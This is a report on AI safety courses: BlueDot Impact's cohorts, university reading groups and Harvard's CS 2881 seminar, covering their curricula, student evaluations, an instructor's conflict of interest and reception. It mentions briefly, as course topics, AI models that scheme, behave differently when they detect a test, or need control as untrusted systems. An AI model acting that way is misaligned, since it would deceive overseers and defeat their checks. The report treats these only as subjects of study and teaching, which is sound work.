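BlueDot's courses grew out of an AI safety discussion group in Cambridge, England. In 2020, the group's experts and newcomers read papers together without any introduction to the field, and newcomers often stopped coming. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, offered to put together a curriculum, which became AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

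Ngo and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, tested the curriculum in early 2021 with ten organizers of local groups. That summer, 168 people took a seven-week online version in groups of about five. Each week they read for about two hours and met with a facilitator for an hour and a half. They could then do a four-week project. About 120 of them, or 71%, attended at least three-quarters of the discussions.

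Jamie Bernardi recalls in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's* that he had taken four years to reach the forefront of the field and began running the courses because he saw a need for "a faster on-ramp". He and two co-founders set up BlueDot Impact in 2022. By the round that began in February 2023, the course had eight weeks of reading and discussion before the project, according to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*.

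### BlueDot's courses in 2026

BlueDot Impact offers several free courses online, some of them outside AI safety:

| Course | Hours | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| The Future of AI | 2, self-paced | None |
| AGI Strategy | 25 | Open to all backgrounds |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 | Basic knowledge of how language models are trained |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 30 | Coding experience; the technical course first is recommended |
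| Frontier AI Governance | 40 | AGI Strategy first is recommended |
| Biosecurity | 30 | No biology needed |

The governance course used to take 25 hours, but BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* now gives 40.

Of BlueDot Impact's courses, *Technical AI Safety* is the closest to Harvard's. It is meant for researchers, engineers and "high-potential people early in their careers", though people who don't quite fit can still apply. BlueDot doesn't appear to give applicants a programming test. It offers people without the background a two-hour introduction to AI, far less than the preparation for Hendrycks's course.

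Participants can take the course over six weeks, at five hours a week, or over six days, at five hours a day. Each unit consists of two to three hours of reading and writing, followed by a two-hour video call with about eight other participants and an AI safety expert. BlueDot matches people by availability. The course covers training from human feedback, interpretability, evaluations, control and the supervision of advanced systems.

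One participant wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the discussions were the best part of the structure, and began an interpretability project because of the course. That is a good result for a 30-hour course, though people who write about a course online are probably more enthusiastic than most participants.

Participants do research afterward in a separate course, the Project Sprint. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* describes 25 hours of project work, with a weekly one-hour check-in with an expert and about eight peers. Some projects resemble Harvard's replications. The titles in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) include a reproduction of a study of whether language models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, and an audit of a benchmark for moral sycophancy. Another post recommends having AI write the project's code, so BlueDot, like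 Harvard, faces the question of what a finished project shows about its author.

People who complete a BlueDot course can get a digital certificate to show employers. It carries no university credit.

### Where the participants and the money come from

BlueDot Impact reports that over 10,000 people have taken its courses, up from 400 in its first AI safety course in 2022, and that it has raised $71 million. Much of this came from the foundation Good Ventures, which records a grant of $25,649,888 over three years. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks and is now called Coefficient Giving, recommended the grant. BlueDot lists Coefficient Giving among its alumni's employers.

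BlueDot has weaker evidence about careers than about demand. Longterm Wiki repeats BlueDot's figure that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but this is self-reported, and there is no comparison group of similar people who didn't take the course. Many applied to the course because they already wanted such a job, so some would have found one anyway.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. A quarter of the more than 6,000 alumni listed alongside it would be over 1,500 people, but BlueDot elsewhere says that "100s" of the 10,000 people it has trained now work on making AI go well. Perhaps the 25% covers only graduates who answered a survey, or "impactful" includes other kinds of work. Either way, the figure doesn't measure how many careers the courses changed.

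### The cohort model on campus

The organizers in Cambridge encouraged local groups to run their own versions and offered them guides and other resources. MIT AI Alignment's reading group is called AI Safety Fundamentals, the name BlueDot used for its courses for several years. Students meet weekly for eight weeks in small sections led by experienced teaching assistants. The group assigns no work outside the meetings, but it offers a self-paced introduction to machine learning.

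This makes the group easier to fit around a full set of classes, but it leaves less time to read a difficult paper. BlueDot participants, by contrast, spend at least half their hours reading and writing.

The summer 2026 curriculum from MIT AI Alignment covers much of what BlueDot splits between AGI Strategy and its technical course. It goes from forecasts of AI progress through deception, bioterrorism and cyberwarfare to interpretability and the control of untrusted models. It covers more law than BlueDot's technical course, including liability for harm and US export controls on China. The group also revises the curriculum quickly. Between spring and summer, it added evaluation awareness and a newer interpretability method to one week of the course.

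Other groups ask more of participants. Those at the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) meet in person for two and a half hours a week over 13 weeks, and must attend seven of nine sessions and complete a final project to earn a certificate. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer* (2025) offered local groups a choice of curricula, including BlueDot's on governance, and reported a 63% completion rate for an earlier round. ML Safety Scholars had a similar rate even though it paid a stipend, but it also required far more work.

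### Recruitment and counterarguments

BlueDot is open about wanting to change people's careers. It calls itself "a talent pipeline, not just a course", looks for promising participants during the course and introduces them to hiring managers. This might make it harder for a participant to conclude that the risks are exaggerated. BlueDot tells people who don't know which direction they want that its *AGI Strategy* course will help them choose between technical research, governance, biosecurity and starting something new, all of which involve working on the problem.

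BlueDot Impact does include disagreement. For its *Course portfolio vision*, staff spoke to more than 50 AI safety experts, whose proposals ranged from central government control of AI training to fully decentralized training, though all of them had chosen to work on AI safety. The *AGI Strategy* unit list also includes a session on objections, but it comes in the fourth of five units, after one on how AI could cause harm, while Barak's class at Harvard read the case for AI as a normal technology in its first week.

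The same problem came up in ML Safety Scholars. Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the program made them think AI safety was more important, and one said less important. Woodside later wrote that he should have included more counterarguments. Some students became less interested in doing the research themselves, which he didn't see as a failure because one purpose of the program was to let them find out whether it suited them.

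### What students give up without a seminar

The main advantage of these courses is that they are free. Harvard has to cap enrollment, while a recorded lecture can reach any number of people at almost no extra cost. But a student working alone through Hendrycks's assignments has nobody to ask when the code runs but the idea behind it is wrong.

BlueDot's cohorts provide more conversation, with one facilitator for about eight people, compared with one teaching fellow for every 17 or so students at Harvard and one assistant for every 13 in ML Safety Scholars. But a BlueDot facilitator leads a two-hour discussion, while Harvard's fellows also reviewed project proposals and graded papers. BlueDot participants have to go on to the Project Sprint to get technical feedback, and its weekly hour with an expert amounts to about seven minutes per person.

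Credit also matters for a practical reason, because without it, someone in a reading group has to add AI safety to a full schedule. Many ML Safety Scholars put in 30 or more hours a week, which would be very hard to fit around a degree. The Center got that much work from them by running the program in the summer and paying them.

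## How students, researchers and funders received the Harvard course

Harvard asked students to evaluate CS 2881 at the end of the fall 2025 term, and most of those who replied liked it a lot. Of the 65 students, 44 responded, though many skipped questions. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it a mean of 4.43 out of 5, compared with a department mean of 3.99. Twenty-three of them chose "excellent", and one chose "fair", the lowest rating anyone gave.

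| Question in Harvard's evaluation | Answers | CS 2881 mean | Department mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on students' work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |
| Instructor overall | 29 | 4.55 | 4.40 |
| Instructor's accessibility outside class | 24 | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| Instructor's feedback on assignments | 16 | 3.94 | 4.37 |

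Feedback was the weak point, though students' experiences of it varied widely. Of the 32 who answered, twelve called the feedback on their work excellent and nine called it fair or unsatisfactory. One wrote that it was "thorough and helpful" and another that there was "barely any". This may be partly because so much depended on one person. Every group had to discuss its final project with a teaching fellow, and Rinberg, the head teaching fellow, says most groups came to him, so he had to limit each group to 30 minutes.

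### How much the ratings show

Thirty of the 65 students gave no overall rating, and they may have liked the course less. The other 35 gave it an average of 4.43. The average for the whole class would fall to the department's 3.99 only if the missing ratings averaged about 3.5, almost a full point lower. That is possible, but it would be a large gap. The department's figure also leaves out students who didn't respond.

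Selective admission is harder to correct for. The staff chose students partly for their interest in the subject, and applicants had to do a programming assignment over the summer to be considered. The department's average presumably includes required courses that some students take reluctantly. Students picked for enthusiasm would probably rate even an ordinary seminar fairly well, so Barak's teaching can't explain the whole difference.

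Harvard also asked whether the course had affected students' plans for study or work. Of the 32 students who answered, 18 said "quite a bit" or "very much so", and only one said "not at all". The other 33 students didn't answer, so the share of the whole class affected that strongly could be anywhere from 28% to 78%.

But nobody recorded the students' plans in September, so their answers can't be compared with what they intended then. Students also weren't asked in which direction their plans had changed, so one who decided that the field wasn't for them could have ticked the same box as one who decided to join it. One student wrote that the course had strengthened an existing desire to work in AI safety, which is different from recruiting someone new.

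Students' written answers about their views were similarly mixed. One student now thinks AI safety is "the world's most important problem". Another takes some misalignment risks more seriously but still expects AI to be a normal technology in the near future, with harms like scams, cyberattacks and lost jobs. A third student, who had found interpretability the most promising approach before the course, came to see other approaches as promising too.

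The teaching staff ran their own survey, which 21 of the 69 students answered. Rinberg had ChatGPT summarize the responses and edited the summary very little. The summary is about as positive as Harvard's report and includes similar complaints, but many of the same students probably answered both surveys, so the second adds less evidence than it might seem to.

### Technical depth

In *Call for suggestions*, Barak wrote that he intended 80% of the course to be technical, because he gets "antsy" without enough math and code. Several students thought it was less technical than that. They found the lectures speculative, especially those on AI's effects on society, and asked for more on interpretability methods or on how developers train models. One called the course "Fake, but in an interesting way" and told future students not to expect to learn more machine learning.

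Other students in the class called it "very technical" or "technical without being overbearing". Barak had admitted undergraduates, graduate students, engineers and law students, so a lecture could be too shallow for some and demanding for others.

Whether Barak reached his 80% target depends on which parts of the course are counted. Judging by their titles, only about half of the 13 sessions in 2025 were mainly technical. But the projects and student experiments were nearly all technical, and including them brings the course closer to the target. Barak had noticed the problem by late September, when he wrote in his mid-semester post that the lectures were sometimes more "philosophical" and that he always fears students learn less that way. But he thought weekly homework would be hard to set in such a broad course.

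Students seem to have had time for more work. They reported spending an average of 5.5 hours a week on the course outside class. Ten of 32 found it easy or very easy, five found it difficult, and nobody found it very difficult. Some asked for problem sets or extra mini-projects. One student who had enjoyed Homework Zero was surprised that the class was "completely reading-based".

Rinberg disagrees and thinks the course had the right number of assignments. He would instead give clearer guidance on the optional weekly experiments, which took a lot of work, and start giving credit for them. This seems like a good compromise, because students would get more practice without the staff having to grade 65 problem sets a week. The course may have to assign less reading to make time for the experiments. One student said that assigning more than 150 pages made people start skimming early, and suggested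 using excerpts.

It is hard to tell whether the 2026 course is more technical. The new sessions cover technical subjects like cyber capabilities, but also regulation and model welfare. The lecture on training now also covers inference, which is how a trained model produces its answers, so students who wanted more of that material may have gotten some.

### Discussion and dissent

The most serious criticism in Harvard's evaluation was that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student who wrote this thought much of that work was speculative and "riddled with problems", and wanted the whole class to debate it. For example, the student said Barak often brought up critics of AI's effect on the climate, whom he partly disagrees with, but never held a class discussion on the subject.

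The same student blamed the recordings because the staff put almost every session on YouTube, which the student thought would keep discussions from ever becoming too controversial. The classroom's group tables also made it hard to see everyone else.

These complaints appear several times in almost the same words, under different questions, so they probably come from one person. The ratings suggest that most students felt differently:

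- 29 of 31 agreed that most students listened with an open mind and a willingness to change their views.
- 27 of 29 agreed that they felt comfortable expressing their views on controversial topics.
- Barak scored 4.59 for encouraging discussion, slightly above the department's 4.49.

On both of the first two questions, one student disagreed and one strongly disagreed.

This is decent evidence that students felt free to speak. It is weaker evidence against the charge of deferring to industry, because people who broadly agree with their lecturers will feel comfortable whether or not anyone challenges the lecturers. According to Rinberg's summary, the staff's survey also found a "reasonably strong desire" for more time to question guest speakers and contested claims, so more than one student wanted more argument. Only a few objected to the recordings.

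Barak did build some disagreement into the reading, starting with the case for AI as a normal technology in the first week. A group exercise on writing rules for a model also ran so long that he had to postpone that week's experiment, and he found the discussion "fascinating". Still, three students reading opposite sides of a question at home is different from one of them asking an Anthropic researcher why anyone should believe the results.

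The recordings let people outside Harvard follow the course. The 2025 course page included a promise to respect outside speakers' requests not to be filmed, and a warning that the fixed camera might not capture discussions well. It included no similar promise to students. Stopping the camera when the discussion starts would be a simple remedy.

In 2026 the class moved to a different room, but recording continued. Barak (2026) posted student notes that link to videos of at least three of the first six lectures.

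### Late instructions and scattered platforms

Many of the other complaints were about organization, and the staff mostly accepted them. When the 2025 term began, the staff had written in the syllabus only that they would decide on assignments later. One student had not budgeted time for a second team project. A mini-project group was unsure how closely it had to match the published results and had to ask near the deadline. Another student said requirements or deadlines sometimes changed with less than a week to go.

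The final project began in early November and was due in early December. Rinberg recommends starting it earlier and sharing the grading criteria in advance. In 2025, the staff sometimes gave out work before they had finished the criteria. He thinks this did little harm because students at roughly graduate level could guess what the staff wanted, though some evidently couldn't or disliked having to.

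One student thought Barak seemed "checked-out" from about the middle of the semester and that one teaching fellow did most of the work. Others called him the best lecturer they had ever had, or praised his relaxed office hours. His accessibility rating was below the department's average, which slightly supports the complaint, but 13 of the 24 students who answered that question chose "excellent".

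The clearest improvement in 2026 is the move to Canvas, which at least partly addresses the complaint about scattered platforms. The teaching staff is also larger, which should help with feedback if the class hasn't grown by as much. The public material doesn't show whether students now get project instructions and grading criteria earlier.

### Barak's position at OpenAI

Barak was open about his conflict of interest from the start. He disclosed his job and wrote on the 2025 course page that the class would discuss models from several companies and that students should feel free to use them. Anyone uncomfortable with the conflict could contact him, the other staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. He added that he would count it as a success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors.

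Disclosing a bias helps students allow for it but doesn't remove it, as Barak acknowledged in his mid-semester post. He found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI and knew its work better, including its specification for how models should behave and its method of training them to reason about safety rules. He wasn't sure how well he was handling the problem and said he would eventually hear from the students.

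A commenter was surprised that outside speakers were hard to get, wrote that many AI safety programs find them by sending cold emails, and offered to help. Barak replied with a list of seven confirmed speakers from outside OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one each from Google DeepMind, METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. He explained that his "hit rate" was higher at OpenAI, where he also had a better idea of who would suit the class.

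The list and the readings both ease the worry that students would hear only OpenAI's side. Of the five papers required before the lecture on training, two came from OpenAI, two from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from Anthropic.

It is a weaker answer to the student who complained about industry as a whole. Eight of the eleven outside speakers, including four from OpenAI, worked for companies that build the most capable models, and the other three worked for organizations that specialize in testing or controlling such models. None of the eleven was there as a university researcher or a government official. The schedule also lists only OpenAI staff as speakers for the sessions on content policies and economic impacts, and a company has an obvious interest in how those subjects are presented. In 2026 Barak gave the economics session to two academic economists, which was an improvement.

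None of the comments in Harvard's evaluation accuses Barak of favoring OpenAI. Several students cited access to people at AI companies as a reason to take the course, and one thanked him for providing OpenAI credits, which pay for use of the company's models. But Harvard didn't ask directly about the conflict of interest, and students who hope to work at these companies may be slow to notice a bias toward them or reluctant to complain about it to a professor who works at one.

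The subject came up again in a comment on Rinberg's reflections on LessWrong. The commenter was glad that the course existed but worried about its closeness to OpenAI, which had written that it wanted to develop AI capable of recursive self-improvement. The commenter compared developing such AI to building "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria made of mirror-image molecules that could be extremely dangerous, and thought it might be right not to do it at all. The commenter feared that courses like this would dismiss such concerns and concentrate on short-term harms that embarrass AI companies.

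Another commenter replied that working for OpenAI isn't a problem, provided the instructor makes clear that many reasonable people consider what AI companies do highly irresponsible. The commenter somewhat trusted Barak to do so, but thought it was a bigger problem that people who are very worried about AI rarely get to teach such courses, because few of them become computer science professors.

Barak gave recursive self-improvement a full session in both years, so the first commenter was wrong on that point. But the required readings in 2025 were mostly about whether it would happen and how fast, and a class can study that for three hours without asking whether OpenAI should be trying to bring it about. Daniel Kokotajlo, who spoke in the 2026 session, was probably in a better position to ask whether it should.

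The conflict became more visible on October 22, 2026, when the schedule listed "Sam Altman Q&A; Open-Source Models". Barak, who works for OpenAI, was hosting its chief executive. Students rarely get to question someone with that much influence over how AI develops, and a question-and-answer session at least gives them more chance to push back than a speech would. There doesn't seem to be a public account of the session, so how much they pushed back is unknown.

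### Press coverage and reaction online

Another OpenAI executive spoke at Harvard the same day. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball told an audience at the government department that people in the AI industry now see it as inevitable that machines will displace humans as the driving force in society, and urged listeners to reject this view. Neither the Crimson nor the national press appears to have covered Altman's session or CS 2881 itself, so the documented reception comes mainly from students and people who already follow AI safety.

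On LessWrong, readers were more interested in how Barak taught the course than in what his students found. His mid-semester post had 109 points, a score based on readers' votes, and his call for suggestions had 53 points and 23 comments. The student posts listed on *CS 2881r*, LessWrong's page for the course, had 50 points in total and no comments. Rinberg values public posts partly because they help students show their work to employers, and posts can do that without a large audience. But the students got almost no criticism from outside researchers, which would have been useful in a course that already had little feedback.

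The call for suggestions had more influence. For example, a Redwood Research employee, who admitted bias, wanted much of the course to cover AI systems that scheme and ways to contain them. Barak agreed that he wanted to discuss why models might behave differently when they detect a test. He later devoted a session to scheming, and Redwood's Shlegeris was one of the speakers.

Several people asked for more on the hardest parts of alignment. One suggested teaching "barriers", which are reasons why whole classes of solutions can't work. Complexity theorists, for example, have proved that certain kinds of argument can't settle whether P equals NP. A similar barrier in alignment would be that a method fails if it relies on first watching how a superhuman AI behaves, because the first mistake might be fatal. Another commenter replied that people who attack the hardest problem directly tend to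 get stuck, so work that looks indirect may be the only way to make progress. Barak's empirical course was closer to this second view.

### Attempts to copy the course

Rinberg wrote his post largely for people who want to start a similar course, and he thinks more universities should. Much of his advice is practical:

- Choose students who want to learn, since the staff relied on them to make sense of incomplete instructions. He doubts the course would have gone as well as an undergraduate course.
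- Keep the compulsory project meetings. Students prepare for them, and a fellow who knows the field can judge a project quickly.
- Don't worry too much about famous guests. Barak is unusually well connected, but Rinberg believes a very similar course could work without well-known speakers.
- Expect the staff to spend a lot of time on it, particularly in the first year.

The advice about guests is the most doubtful. Students mentioned the speakers more often than almost anything else when they listed the course's strengths, and some named Nanda, Lindsey and Carlini. A course without guest speakers could still teach people to replicate papers, but it might be less popular. Rinberg is unsure whether his long list of project ideas was worth the effort, since only about five groups used an idea from it, though he would make the list again.

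Other people have tried to help the course spread. A LessWrong commenter added its curriculum to the self-study page of AISafety.com, a directory for people who want to enter the field. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds BlueDot Impact, commented under Rinberg's post that they would be excited to see more universities run the seminar. The grantmaker linked to a form for interested professors and graduate students, and said the organization might help with administrative costs. Rinberg says he had already begun talking to people at other institutions.

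No other university appears to have copied the Harvard course. The closest equivalent is *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a 2026–27 graduate course from the Fields Academy in Toronto. It lists Barak's lecture notes under "similar courses", next to those of Roger Grosse at Toronto and Lionel Levine at Cornell. The course has no formal prerequisites, the grade depends on a final project, and one week covers mathematical models of agents that seek power or accept correction. That is closer to Stanford's theoretical course than to Harvard's.

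Other professors may do no more than borrow from Barak's course in this way. Barak wrote before the first year that he had "never been able to teach from someone else's material", and they may well feel the same about his.
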